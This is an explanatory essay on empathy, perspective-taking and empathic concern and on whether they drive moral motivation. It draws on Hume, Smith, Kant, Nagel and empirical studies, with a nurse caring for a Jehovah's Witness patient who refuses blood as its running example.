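# Empathy, Perspective-Taking and the Weight of Other People's Values

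## What empathy, perspective-taking and concern are

In ordinary English, empathy is the capacity to share or understand what someone else is going through. Psychologists and philosophers use the word for several states, and they disagree about which of these, if any, lead people to treat one another well.

A woman is losing blood after an operation, and her doctors recommend a transfusion of red cells. She refuses because she is a Jehovah's Witness, a member of a Christian denomination whose followers regard blood as sacred. She is lucid and calm, and she knows that she may die. The nurse at her bedside does not share her faith. American law leaves the nurse little choice about what to do, though it does not govern what the nurse feels or thinks. In Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026), the bioethicists Rafael Escandon and Ian Wolfe cite a 1965 case in which the Illinois Supreme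 Court reversed the order that had let doctors transfuse a Witness named Bernice Brooks against her wishes. AHRQ PSNet's *no blood please*, a commentary on a US government patient-safety site, concludes that staff must follow a lucid adult's directions.

The patient's daughter is in the room too, and she is terrified. The nurse may walk in and grow tense before she notices why. Psychologists call this emotional contagion, in which people catch a feeling from those around them and experience it simply as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy* gives the example of a newborn who cries on hearing another newborn cry, probably without distinguishing itself from the other. Affective empathy requires more than contagion, and the nurse has it when she feels something like the daughter's fear, feels it because the daughter does, and knows where the feeling comes from.

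The patient herself is calm, so a nurse who is frightened on her behalf is not sharing her feeling. Some writers allow a looser match. The psychologist Martin Hoffman, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, requires only a feeling that fits the other person's situation better than one's own, so an adult can empathise with a child who plays happily, unaware of a serious illness. That seems fair for the child, who would presumably be sad if it understood, but the patient already understands her situation and still isn't frightened.

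The nurse can also try to work out how her patient sees the situation. This is perspective-taking, or cognitive empathy, which means imagining or inferring what another person thinks, feels or wants, whether or not one shares the feeling. It may take very little imagination, since a nurse who has read a leaflet on the Witnesses' teaching can infer what her patient will say. If she does use her imagination, she can imagine how she would feel in the patient's place with her own beliefs (imagine-self), in which case she would want the blood. Or she can imagine how the situation feels to this woman, who believes that accepting the blood would wrong God (imagine-other).

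In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the social psychologist Batson (2009) says that imagining oneself in another person's place can provide clues when one knows little about them. But he warns that people can get wrapped up in their own reactions and lose sight of the person in need. They may also condemn the other person if they decide they would have reacted more sensibly. For example, a nurse who imagines herself in a patient's place may think "I would never do this to my daughter" and think less of the patient. Perspective-taking does not imply goodwill either. Batson mentions chess players and negotiators, who work out what an opponent wants in order to thwart it.

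Empathic concern, also called sympathy or compassion, is feeling for someone and wanting them to do well, without necessarily feeling what they feel. In one of Batson's examples, a bystander feels a great deal for an unconscious accident victim, who has no feelings to share. The primatologist Frans de Waal, commenting on the essay, objected to so sharp a distinction. In his view, the other person's situation becomes partly one's own, and the line between self and other matters less than Batson thinks.

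That distinction matters a good deal for personal distress, a self-focused reaction to another's suffering that may lead someone to leave rather than help. The nurse who cannot bear to be in the room and asks a colleague to swap patients is feeling personal distress. If she stays and asks whether the patient would like someone from her congregation to visit, she is probably feeling concern, though she may be just as upset.

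Outside the laboratory, empathy, perspective-taking and concern tend to occur together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone at the funeral of a friend's child may catch the sadness in the room, imagine how the parents feel, feel sorry for them, and also resent losing the afternoon. *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition* (Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2022) cites research on daily life in which perspective-taking, contagion and concern occurred in isolation only 5% of the time. Experimenters take care to separate these states because they can still have different effects.

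### Where the words come from

Much of the confusion is old. David Hume and Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers who built theories of morality on fellow-feeling, used "sympathy" for most of what the nurse has just gone through. "Empathy" began in the theory of art. The German philosopher Theodor Lipps used *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", to explain why beauty strikes a viewer as directly as colour does. He thought that looking at an object sets off an inner sense of movement, which the viewer then experiences as if it were in the object. He extended the idea to people, suggesting that someone who sees an angry face tends to imitate it inwardly and therefore sees the anger in the face.

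The psychologist Edward Titchener translated *Einfühlung* as "empathy" in 1909. Lanzoni (2012), in *Empathy in Translation*, partly credits James Ward of Cambridge with the translation. She also shows that in Titchener's laboratory the word meant projecting imagined bodily movements, and the feelings that go with them, into an object. It did not mean understanding other minds. *Introspection and empathy* (2014) warns that the line historians draw from Titchener to modern neuroscience traces the history of a term, not of a concept.

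Later psychologists defined empathy in two different ways. In 1969 Hogan defined it as an intellectual or imaginative grasp of another's state of mind. In the same year Stotland defined it as reacting emotionally because someone else has, or is about to have, an emotion, which includes envy and even pleasure at another's misfortune. Usage has not settled since. When Batson writes that empathy produces altruism, he means empathic concern. Stietz, Jauk and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking*, reserve the word for sharing feelings. Decety and Cowell, in *Friends or Foes*, call the concept muddy and suggest that it may be best to abandon it. Two writers who seem to disagree about whether empathy is good for morality may therefore be talking about different things, and readers of Hume and Smith have to check which sense is meant in each passage.

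### How researchers measure these states

A standard questionnaire is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. Mark Davis developed it because earlier questionnaires added thinking and feeling into a single score. Davis (1980), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, began with more than fifty statements and had students rate from 0 to 4 how well each described them. He then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people tend to answer alike, and ended with four scales of seven items each:

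- Perspective-taking: trying to see other people's side of things.
- Empathic concern: tender or protective feelings for people in trouble.
- Personal distress: going to pieces in emergencies and tense situations.
- Fantasy: getting absorbed in the characters of novels and films.

More than 1,100 students filled in the final version. Those who reported more perspective-taking also reported somewhat more concern (a correlation of .33 among men and .30 among women, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and somewhat less distress (−.16 and −.29). Concern and distress were almost unrelated (.11 and .01), so feeling for others and being overwhelmed by their troubles are separate habits, at least as people describe themselves.

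The wording of the items makes it hard to settle an argument about empathy with these scores, for two reasons. First, the perspective-taking total combines imagine-self and imagine-other, since one item is about imagining how I would feel in another person's place and another is about how things look to a friend. A nurse who can only picture wanting the blood herself may therefore score as high as one who sees why her patient does not want it. Second, none of the four scales measures affective empathy with real people; the nearest item is about the feelings of characters in a novel. Jordan, Amir and Bloom (2016), in *Are empathy and concern psychologically distinct?*, wrote new scales for feeling what others feel and found that the answers formed a different factor from answers about concern. Perspective-taking grouped with concern, although a simple division into thinking and feeling would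 separate them.

Performance tests do not depend on self-description in the same way. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which the review *(State) empathy* describes, participants look at a photograph of a pair of eyes and choose which of four answers describes the person's emotional state. Video tasks are more like a conversation. A speaker tells a camera about a good or bad event in his life and rates his own feelings moment by moment. A viewer then rates, also moment by moment, what she thinks he feels. Her empathic accuracy is how closely her ratings match his. If she rates her own feelings instead, the same comparison shows how much she shares his.

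Other researchers record heart rate, skin conductance or brain activity while people watch someone suffer. Seeing someone in pain activates the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex. Stietz and colleagues report that activity patterns in these regions during one's own pain predict the patterns during another person's pain, and vice versa. They also report that the pattern for another person's pain predicts responses to another person's disgust and to unfairness. The signal may therefore reflect unpleasantness in general, and a scan alone could not show that the nurse was feeling what the daughter felt.

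These measures agree poorly with one another. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants and found that people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy accounted for about 1% of the variance in their test performance. Sunahara and colleagues, with 2,376 participants, found little evidence that self-reported perspective-taking or contagion was related to accuracy or shared feeling. How easily people recognised their own emotions was a better predictor. Questionnaire scores were also nearly unrelated to brain responses in *New Vistas for the Relationship between Empathy and Political Ideology*, where the response to others' pain correlated .02 with Davis's concern scale and −.05 with his perspective-taking scale.

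Measures of affective empathy seem to agree a little more than measures of cognitive empathy. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* reports a correlation between a questionnaire and a picture-based test of .31 for affective empathy and −.06 for cognitive empathy. But in the affective part of the picture test, people rate their own reactions, so the .31 correlation is largely between two self-reports.

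Some of the gap is expected, because a questionnaire measures what people usually do, or believe they do, while a test measures what they can do when an experimenter asks them to try. One nurse may often try to see her patients' point of view and keep getting it wrong, while another may read faces well but seldom try. Sunahara and colleagues add that people answer general questions about themselves from general beliefs, which may have little to do with how they respond on a given occasion.

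Neither point seems sufficient, though. In Murphy and Lilienfeld's data, people's ratings of their *ability* matched their test results no better than ratings of their habits did, so the difference between habit and ability doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. People are probably poor judges of how well they read others, since few ever hear about it when they have misread someone. A study that finds helpful people scoring high on an empathy questionnaire therefore mainly shows that helpful people see themselves as empathic.

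### Judging, being moved, and what the patient values

If the nurse concludes that she ought to respect the refusal, she has made a moral judgement, but that judgement may not be what moves her to act. She might think it right to withhold the blood, yet withhold it only because she is afraid of a lawsuit. Moral motivation is being moved to do what one thinks is right, or to benefit others for their own sake. The two can conflict, as when the nurse thinks it right to withhold the blood but, out of concern for a woman who may die, wants to plead with her to take it. Batson distinguishes altruism, the wish to increase another's welfare as an end in itself, from principlism, the wish to uphold a principle such as justice. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can sincerely judge an act right and have no motivation to do it. Whoever is correct, an experiment showing that a feeling changes people's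 moral judgements does not show that it changes their behaviour.

Similarly, the patient's preference differs from her value. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and she clearly prefers no transfusion to a transfusion. Her value is what she holds to be important and takes as her reason for that ranking. Until recently, a nurse might have thought she could learn the patient's value from the chart. Then, on 18 September 2026, the Governing Body of Jehovah's Witnesses announced in *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components* that accepting red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets is a matter of personal conscience, although the refusal of whole blood still stands.

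Two Witnesses might both have refused red cells that August for different reasons. One cared above all about keeping to the teaching, and she may now accept them. The other is convinced in her own conscience that she must not take another person's blood, so the announcement changes nothing for her. A nurse who knew only their preference could not have said which of them would change her mind, or what either would lose by giving in.

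The nurse may also learn all of this, be able to state the patient's reasons as well as the patient can, and still treat them as much less important than what she would want for herself. The weight of a preference, interest or value is how much it ought to count in a decision, and it is not obvious that knowing a value accurately settles its weight. The case leaves open whether people are moved to act for others by sharing their feelings, understanding them, being concerned for them, or something else. It also leaves open whether knowing what other people prefer is enough to give what they value its proper weight.

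## The view that sharing feelings moves people to act morally

The case for affective empathy starts from the difference between knowing that someone is suffering and being moved by it. A nurse can read in the notes that a patient's daughter is terrified, believe it, and carry on with her round. As Denham explains in *Empathy and Moral Motivation*, helping others often conflicts with looking after oneself, so a motive to help has to be strong enough to overcome self-interest as well as indifference. Even a detailed and accurate description of someone's pain may leave a reader unmoved, but sharing the pain hurts, at least a little, and people want pain to stop.

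### How a feeling passes from one person to another

In *Of the love of fame*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume describes how one person comes to share another's feeling. He calls this sympathy, though it is close to what psychologists now call affective empathy. The observer first notices signs of the feeling in the other person's face and conversation. These give her an idea of the feeling, which she at first takes only as a fact about the other person. The idea then turns into an impression, Hume's word for an actual sensation or emotion rather than the thought of one. He believes that ideas and impressions have the same content and differ only in force and vividness, so an idea of fear that became vivid enough would be fear.

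The extra vividness comes from the observer's awareness of herself. Hume thinks that people are intensely aware of themselves at every moment, and that some of this intensity passes to whatever they connect with themselves. All human beings resemble one another, so the nurse can sympathise to some extent with anyone. She sympathises more easily with a daughter who speaks her language, is standing next to her, or is her cousin.

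People can also come to share a feeling by starting from its causes. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume imagines watching the preparations for an operation, in the days before anaesthetics, and says that the bandages and heated irons would fill him with pity and terror before the surgery began. He adds that we can't perceive another person's passion directly and have to infer it from its causes or effects. Sharing, as Hume describes it, therefore already depends on perspective-taking, at least in the basic sense of working out what someone feels. Those who think that understanding is enough disagree with him mainly about whether the idea of another person's feeling must then become a feeling of one's own.

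Hume himself raises an obvious objection to the idea that approval comes from sympathy. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers and more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet we approve of the same good qualities in China as in England. He answers that we correct for distance. If everyone judged characters only from their own position, they could hardly talk to one another about them, so they settle on "steady and general points of view" and judge a man by his effects on the people around him, whoever those people are. Similarly, a beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody concludes that it has become less beautiful. Hume may feel more affection for his own servant than for Marcus Brutus, but he doesn't call the servant the better man, because he knows he would feel more for Brutus if he were as close to him.

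Hume admits, however, that the correction sometimes changes only what people say, and that their passions often do not follow. He also says that a badly planned house can displease him on its owner's behalf even though he refuses to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. The sympathy behind a moral judgement can therefore be too faint to make anyone act, which seriously limits sympathy as a theory of moral motivation.

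Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), also begins with our interest in other people's fortunes, but he gives imagination a larger role. Smith says that when our brother is on the rack and we are at our ease, we cannot perceive what he suffers through our senses, so we have to imagine what we would feel in his situation. This allows the observer to disagree with the person she observes. She approves of his feeling as fitting if imagining his situation leads her to feel much as he does. But if he is in a rage over a trivial slight, she cannot share his rage and thinks it improper.

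Smith also thinks that we have to correct for our own point of view. He writes later in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that a very small interest of our own seems to matter far more than a stranger's greatest concern, and that we cannot compare the two properly until we imagine ourselves in a different position.

Smith's theory contains both kinds of perspective-taking. In the passage about the rack, he considers what *we* would feel, which is imagine-self. But when he describes consoling a man for the death of his only son, he writes that "I not only change circumstances with you, but I change persons and characters", which is imagine-other. The nurse would judge her patient's calm a mistake if she used imagine-self, but fitting if she used imagine-other.

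### How shared feeling might grow into morality

The psychologist Martin Hoffman, who does not require empathy to be an exact match of feeling, tried to explain how a child goes from catching other people's distress to having a conscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sees a newborn's crying in response to another baby's cry as a rudimentary precursor of empathic distress, which becomes possible once the child can distinguish itself from others.

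Guilt comes from learning that one has caused another person's distress. Suppose a boy hits his sister. Hoffman recommends that their father respond with what he calls inductive discipline rather than a smack. The father points out that the girl is crying and that the boy made her cry. The boy feels some of her distress, and knowing that he caused it turns the feeling into a simple form of guilt. After enough of these episodes, just thinking about hitting her makes him feel bad.

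The philosopher Michael Slote relies on this account in his own work. In an exchange with critics, *A symposium on Michael Slote's The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (Slote, Noddings and colleagues, 2010), he points out that the father need never use a moral word. This matters because an explanation of how children become moral would be circular if it required them to understand "wrong" already. Noddings adds, and Slote agrees, that the method depends on the relationship, since a child who dislikes the adult may just sulk.

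Older children begin to feel empathy for people they have never met and for whole groups. In Hoffman's account, they come to associate this empathy with general principles about care and fairness, which gives the principles emotional force. Adults can act on such a principle without sharing anyone's feelings at the time.

Slote also uses empathy to explain moral approval. When someone helps a frightened stranger out of real warmth, an onlooker who empathises with the helper feels warmed too, and Slote takes this feeling to be approval. He takes disapproval to be the chill the onlooker feels at someone's coldness. The example involves two acts of empathy, the helper's with the stranger and the onlooker's with the helper. Slote also holds that an action is wrong if it shows a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others.

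Slote is much more willing than Hume to accept partiality. He thinks we should rescue miners who are trapped now, even if spending the same money on safety equipment would save more lives later, because present danger engages our empathy more. He would make an exception if the equipment would save enormously more lives. When someone's empathy is too narrow, as with a gangster who cares only for his family, Slote's remedy is education that produces more empathy.

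Annette Baier, one of Slote's critics in the symposium, objects that a killer may act in hot excitement, so warmth is a poor sign of goodness. Slote replies that the excitement hides a cold lack of concern for the victim. That sounds right, but "warmth" now means caring about someone's welfare, rather than a feeling the onlooker might catch from anybody who has it. The onlooker has to recognise that kind of warmth before she can approve of it.

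Baier's objection about justice seems harder to answer. She recalls Hume's case of a man who owes money to a "seditious bigot". We would probably empathize more with the borrower, yet he ought to repay the loan. Slote can say that we are reluctant to cause even a rich man a little distress, and that stealing from the rich is less serious than stealing from the poor. This may explain how bad a theft is, but not why the money belongs to the rich man.

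A third critic, John Cottingham, says that respecting people means letting them pursue their projects even when we utterly fail to empathise with them. On his view, a nurse who withholds the blood has shown her patient enough respect, even if she finds the patient's faith incomprehensible. Slote thinks real respect also requires listening to people and being able to see things from their point of view. But this is largely perspective-taking, which the nurse could manage without feeling what the patient feels.

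### What empathy might be needed for

These writers make different claims about empathy, and an argument against one may not count against the others. Empathy might be necessary for judging what is right, for developing the ability to make such judgements, for being moved to act on them, or for deserving full credit when one does. *In defense of empathy* (Passos-Ferreira, 2015) distinguishes six necessity claims, all of which the philosopher Jesse Prinz rejects, but these four are enough for most purposes.

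Hume and Slote make the claim about judgement. Hume thinks that a stranger's happiness can please us only through sympathy, so without sympathy we would have no reason to approve of a kindness done to him. Slote compares a psychopath who hears that something is wrong to a blind person who hears that something is red. Meghan Masto, another philosopher who has answered Prinz, makes the more cautious claim that empathy is *sometimes* necessary for identifying the right action. For example, a nurse might realise that a joke was cruel only when she felt the patient's humiliation. Passos-Ferreira accepts that people can also condemn an act from a gut reaction, without empathising first.

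Slote also claims that sharing feelings moves people to act morally, and Masto again claims this for some cases. Denham rejects a strong version, on which nobody ever acts on a judgement about another's welfare without empathising at that moment. An overworked nurse may no longer share her patients' feelings but still look after them because she is committed to their care. Experiments in which empathic people help more would not prove the strong version, since they would show only that empathy makes helping more likely. Denham leaves aside moral rules that have little to do with anyone's welfare, such as rules of diet and religious commandments. The patient who refuses blood risks her life to do what she believes is right, and she doesn't need to share anybody's feelings to do it.

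The example of the tired nurse doesn't refute the claim about development, because she might never have become so committed if she hadn't shared other people's feelings as a child. Passos-Ferreira defends this claim for actual human beings, while allowing that other creatures might have a morality without empathy. Prinz proposes that children learn moral emotions by copying those around them. Passos-Ferreira replies that a child can copy a sad face but cannot copy guilt in the same way, because a face doesn't show what the guilt is about or what it prompts the guilty person to do. This is a good objection to imitation. But she counts imagining another's feelings as empathy, as well as sharing them, so she could be right about empathy even if children learn guilt without sharing anyone's feelings.

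Borg (2014), in *From ape empathy to human morality?*, defends a weaker version of this view, on which empathy may be necessary for learning to help others but perhaps not for learning to obey prohibitions. Prinz had cited a 1979 experiment by Nancy Eisenberg-Berg as evidence that empathy enters moral reasoning only in high school. Eisenberg-Berg gave 125 schoolchildren four stories in which one party's needs conflicted with another's. In one, a poor village with just enough food has to decide whether to feed its flooded neighbours. Older children gave more clearly empathic reasons. Borg thinks the stories were too abstract for the younger children, and notes that even second-graders often gave reasons such as "I'd help because he's hungry". She also cites research in which one-year-olds comforted others in distress.

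Borg is probably right that the experiment doesn't show empathy arriving late. Still, a child who says "he's hungry" has noticed a need and thinks it a reason to help, but may not feel anything like hunger. Eisenberg-Berg classed such answers as primitive empathy because children who gave them also tended to give the clearly empathic ones. That is some evidence that the two kinds of answer go together, but not that the child shared a feeling. Denham sees more promise in research on attachment, the bond between infants and those who care for them. In one study, children tended to show more empathy at six and sixteen if they and their mothers had closely matched each other's moods in the first year. But a mother who is good at this at six months is presumably still a good mother at six years, so the early sharing may not have caused the later empathy.

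Masto also makes the claim about moral worth, that a person sometimes deserves the most praise for an action only if empathy played a part in it. If one nurse sits with the frightened daughter because the ward's policy requires it, and another does so because she shares the daughter's fear, most people would think better of the second. It is less clear that they would think better of her than of a third nurse who feels no fear but wants the daughter to have company.

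### From shared pain to concern

Suppose the second nurse feels some of the daughter's fear. Comforting the daughter would relieve it, but so might swapping patients with a colleague, and the fear alone doesn't settle which she will do. (Batson designed experiments to separate the wish for another person's relief from the wish for one's own, by offering people an easy escape.)

Hume faced a version of this problem because he held that we tend to hate whatever makes us uneasy. Pity is uneasiness at someone's misery, so it should make us hate the miserable. In *Of the mixture of benevolence and anger with compassion and malice*, he accepts that weak sympathy does produce something like this, which is why people look down on a peasant but pity a desperate beggar.

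*The Strength of Hume's "Weak" Sympathy* (Cunningham, 2004) reconstructs how strong sympathy has the opposite effect. A very vivid impression of someone's misery also enlivens the observer's ideas of that person's past and future, so she begins to feel his possible pleasures as well as his present pain. Her feelings then rise and fall with his, much as they would if she loved him. This similarity leads her mind from sympathy to love, and she comes to wish him well.

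The last step, from sharing a person's feelings to caring about that person, is doubtful. Hume supports it with the example of two merchants in partnership, who he says come to love each other because they share every profit and loss. Partners may often do so, but a merchant can also want his partner to prosper purely for the sake of the business. Similarly, an observer whose mood depends on a sufferer's could want him to recover only so that she feels better. Philip Mercer, one of the critics Cunningham cites, objects that sympathy as Hume first defines it leaves out practical concern for the other person.

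Sympathy can also be too strong. Hume says that someone who watches a man being tortured on the rack is too horrified to feel any tenderness. Hoffman likewise describes "empathic over-arousal", in which shared feeling turns into personal distress. So shared pain leads to kindness only when it is neither too weak nor too strong, and Hume gives no way to tell in advance how much is right. That makes his theory hard to refute, because whatever people do, a defender can say afterwards that they must have felt the amount that leads to that behavior.

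Defenders can fairly reply that a motive's cause is different from its aim. *The Limits of Benevolence*, an article on Hume, distinguishes the cause of benevolence, another person's pleasure or pain communicated by sympathy, from its object, the person. The nurse's own unease may set off her wish for the daughter to be all right, but the wish is still about the daughter. Smith gives a similar answer to those who call sympathy selfish. He imagines being the bereaved father, not losing a son of his own, so his grief is entirely on the father's account. These replies show that shared feeling can lead to unselfish concern, but they don't explain why it should lead to concern rather than a wish to escape.

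Denham describes the step more fully. At first the nurse merely resonates with the daughter, which is Denham's term for contagion. She becomes attuned when she takes her own feeling as information about what the daughter is going through. If the feeling becomes too intense or lasts too long, it ends in personal distress. Otherwise attunement can develop into concern, which still includes the shared feeling. When John responds in this way to Sally's toothache, his state is unpleasant, it is about Sally, and it makes him want to help her.

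The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks concern may not need shared feeling. He proposes a separate mechanism that leads directly from recognising distress to wanting to relieve it. Denham doubts this for three reasons. Evolution seldom produces a second system for a job that an existing one can do. Children first resonate, then become attuned, and then show concern. The brain regions involved in sharing also evolved earlier than those involved in concern.

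The second and third reasons show at most that sharing feelings comes first. Babies also crawl before they talk, but talking doesn't develop out of crawling. The first reason depends on attunement already producing concern, but by Denham's own account attunement can just as well make people flee, so a more dependable source of concern would not be redundant. An example of Hume's also seems to favour Nichols. Hume says that if he saw a stranger asleep in a field, about to be trampled by horses, he would run to help. The sleeper feels no pain or fear for Hume to share. Hume explains that he would share, in advance, the pain the man was going to feel. It seems at least as likely that he would see the horses and not want the man to get hurt.

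## The view that understanding others and reasoning are enough

Rationalists about moral motivation think that a person who understands another's situation and reasons well about what to do can come to act for the other's sake, whether or not she shares any feeling. For example, someone who sees horses galloping towards a sleeping stranger knows that the stranger is about to get hurt. If she runs to help without sharing any pain, perhaps that knowledge was enough to move her.

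### Why a belief might move nobody

The main obstacle to this view is the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that a belief never leads anyone to act without a desire. In an example from Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel*, the belief that there is ice cream in the fridge gives a reason to go there only to someone who wants ice cream. Similarly, a nurse may believe that sitting with a patient's frightened daughter would calm her. On the Humean theory, the nurse will do so only if she wants the daughter to be calmer or wants something else that sitting there would bring.

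Despite its name, the Humean theory doesn't require shared feeling. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) points out, a Humean can explain moral motivation by many different desires, including the desire for one's neighbours' good opinion. So if the rationalists are wrong, that shows only that people must want something before they act. Affective empathy is just one possible source of that desire.

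One argument for the theory is that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit", which PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes as follows. A belief is meant to match the world, whereas a desire is meant to make the world match it. Acting is an attempt to change the world, so it seems to require a desire. The philosopher Michael Smith adds that no state could have both directions of fit, because it would be incoherent. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare answer that the two directions can concern different things. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. Smith's argument then rests on simplicity, the idea that we should not assume a special kind of belief if ordinary beliefs and desires explain the same actions. *Humean Moral Motivation* supports this idea by comparing humans with other primates, and argues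 that ordinary beliefs and desires could explain moral action too.

Humeans also point out that people with the same moral belief often behave differently. Two people may agree that they have a duty to contribute to famine relief, but one sends money to Oxfam and the other feels no inclination to. Rationalists reply that the second person must have some further belief or a stronger competing motive. A competing motive would explain why he doesn't give, but it doesn't as easily explain why he feels no inclination to.

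Rationalists have a better reply. Many of them accept that anyone who acts has a desire at the time, but hold that a moral belief can produce that desire. Someone who concludes that she ought to keep a promise may want to keep it *because* she reached that conclusion. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, denies that beliefs can do this, and holds that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. On this view, the nurse who decides she ought to sit with the daughter must already have wanted something, such as to comfort frightened people or to do her duty.

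People's motives tend to follow their judgements. If a man decides that helping a stranger matters more than keeping a promise, he usually stops wanting to keep the promise and wants to help. A wish for his neighbours' good opinion would not explain this well, since the neighbours may not have changed their minds. A Humean can answer that the man has a standing desire to do whatever is right. This is possible, but a Humean can suppose such a desire whenever anyone acts on a moral judgement, which makes the theory difficult to test.

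Thomas Nagel tried to weaken the Humean theory in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Philippa Foot, who accepted his argument, gave the example of a man who goes shopping today because he would otherwise be hungry tomorrow. The man wants to avoid being hungry, but on Nagel's view we say so simply because the thought of tomorrow's hunger motivated him to go, and that thought need not have depended on a desire to motivate him. Pigden objects that every son has parents by definition, but his parents still caused him to exist. Likewise, even if acting for an end involves wanting it by definition, the want may still be part of the cause. Pigden seems right. He grants that a belief might conceivably move someone who had no earlier desire, but that doesn't show that it ever happens.

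### Kant's philanthropist

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known example of someone who helps without sympathy. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a man who used to help others out of sympathy is so overcome by grief that he no longer feels any. He still helps because it is his duty, and Kant says that his actions have genuine moral worth only now. The poet Friedrich Schiller joked that someone who enjoys serving his friends had better learn to despise them, so that he can do his duty with aversion. In *Kant on Rational Sympathy*, Vilhauer (2024) thinks the joke is unfair because Kant never recommends getting rid of sympathy. The grief makes the man's character visible by removing the sympathy that could otherwise explain why he helps.

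Kant does not rely on sympathy because people can feel it for the wrong person or at the wrong time. Vilhauer cites Barbara Herman's example of an onlooker who sees a thief struggling with his loot and kindly helps him. Kant himself mentions a judge whose sympathy keeps him from passing a just sentence. By contrast, a nurse who withholds blood because her patient is entitled to refuse it would do the same for a patient she disliked.

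The philanthropist does have a feeling, which Kant calls respect for the moral law. But he doesn't catch it from the people he helps. Kant thinks that reason itself produces it, so his account resembles the rationalist reply that a judgement can create its own motive. (The philosopher Jeanette Kennett has defended a Kantian view by pointing to autistic people who are conscientious despite difficulty in imagining other people's points of view.)

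Twelve years later, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant gives sympathy a larger role. Fahmy (2009), in *Active Sympathetic Participation*, quotes his claim that we have an indirect duty to cultivate our compassionate feelings, and should therefore seek out the poor and not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons. Taking an active part in other people's fate is a duty, but feeling sad with them is not itself one, since nobody can do it at will. Kant also says that nature gave us compassion to do what the thought of duty alone "would not accomplish". Here he seems to admit that reason is not always enough, at least for human beings.

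Some readers try to defend the earlier view by treating sympathy as an aid, while respect for the law still supplies the essential motive. Fahmy thinks this treats sympathy too much as a tool. On her reading, the duty is to engage with people, and cultivated feelings matter because they let us respond to others with sensitivity and understanding. Cultivating them includes asking why we feel nothing for a particular person, and whether envy or resentment is the cause. It also includes resisting feelings we can't endorse, such as a crowd's malicious glee.

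Vilhauer gives sympathy an even larger role. Kant thinks that we should make other people's permissible aims our own, and many of these aims have value only because someone has chosen them. The nurse can't learn from the moral law that her patient would like a visit from a member of her congregation. Vilhauer argues that to adopt such an aim as the patient conceives it, the nurse has to imagine the situation from the patient's point of view, which leads her to feel something like what the patient feels. He calls this rational sympathy because the nurse chooses it and keeps it under control. By contrast, natural sympathy, which Kant compares to catching a disease, is close to emotional contagion.

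If Vilhauer is right, Kant only partly supports the view that understanding and reasoning are enough. But Vilhauer's argument depends on a difference between adopting someone's aim and merely promoting it. A nurse who knows how much the visit matters could phone the congregation without feeling any of the patient's longing, and the visitor would still come. On Vilhauer's account, though, she would not have made the patient's aim her own.

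### Nagel's argument from pain

Nagel wanted to show that reason *requires* people to take account of others, and that a selfish person is making a mistake. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains his argument through a question parents often ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?"

Suppose a man who is tormenting a stranger is asked, as in the question, to imagine a stranger tormenting him. Nagel thinks that he would resent this as well as dislike it, and that his resentment would include the thought that his own pain gave his tormentor a reason to stop. But to a stranger he is just some person, so if his pain gives a stranger a reason to stop, it does so because it is a person's pain. He therefore has to accept that the pain he is causing gives him a reason to stop too.

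He uses imagine-self here, but he doesn't have to feel what his victim feels. He has to notice that his victim can make the same claim on him that he would make on others in the victim's place. The philosopher R. M. Hare later argued from the idea that fully representing someone's preferences means acquiring matching preferences about what should happen if one were in that person's place.

Nagel also states the argument more formally. For him, a reason always has a general form: for every person *p* and every act or event *A*, if *A* has a certain feature, then *p* has some reason to promote *A*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2005) illustrates this with a phone call to a friend, for which there might be either of these principles:

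- If *A* will make someone happy, *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Under the principle about "someone", I have as much reason to call a stranger as a friend if both would enjoy it equally. Philosophers call such a reason agent-neutral. The principle about "*p*'s friend" gives an agent-relative reason, because its condition refers to the person who has the reason. Nagel argued in 1970 that wherever there is an agent-relative reason, there must also be an agent-neutral one. On his view, if I have reason to relieve my pain, everyone has reason to relieve it, and I have reason to relieve theirs.

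Nagel's deeper argument is about describing the world without saying which person in it is me. If I am a patient in pain, I can still say that a certain patient is in pain and has reason to want it stopped. Nagel thinks this judgement should motivate me as much as "I am in pain and have reason to want it stopped", because both are about the same fact. If it no longer motivates me once I leave out that the patient is me, I am not really seeing myself as one person among others who are equally real. He considers this a practical form of solipsism, the belief that only one's own mind exists.

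*The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (Thomas, 2026) describes a reply to Nagel that the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon published in 1974. Sturgeon imagines a baseball player who thinks that the runner on first base has reason to steal second. The thought moves the player because he knows that he is the runner, and it can do so without his doubting that the other players are real. Nagel could rule this out by requiring the player to ignore who he is. But Sturgeon argues that Nagel also has to assume that a reason moves someone only if he can recognise it as his own, or infer from it that he has one. A player who ignored who he was could do neither, so impersonal judgements would move nobody, not even an altruist.

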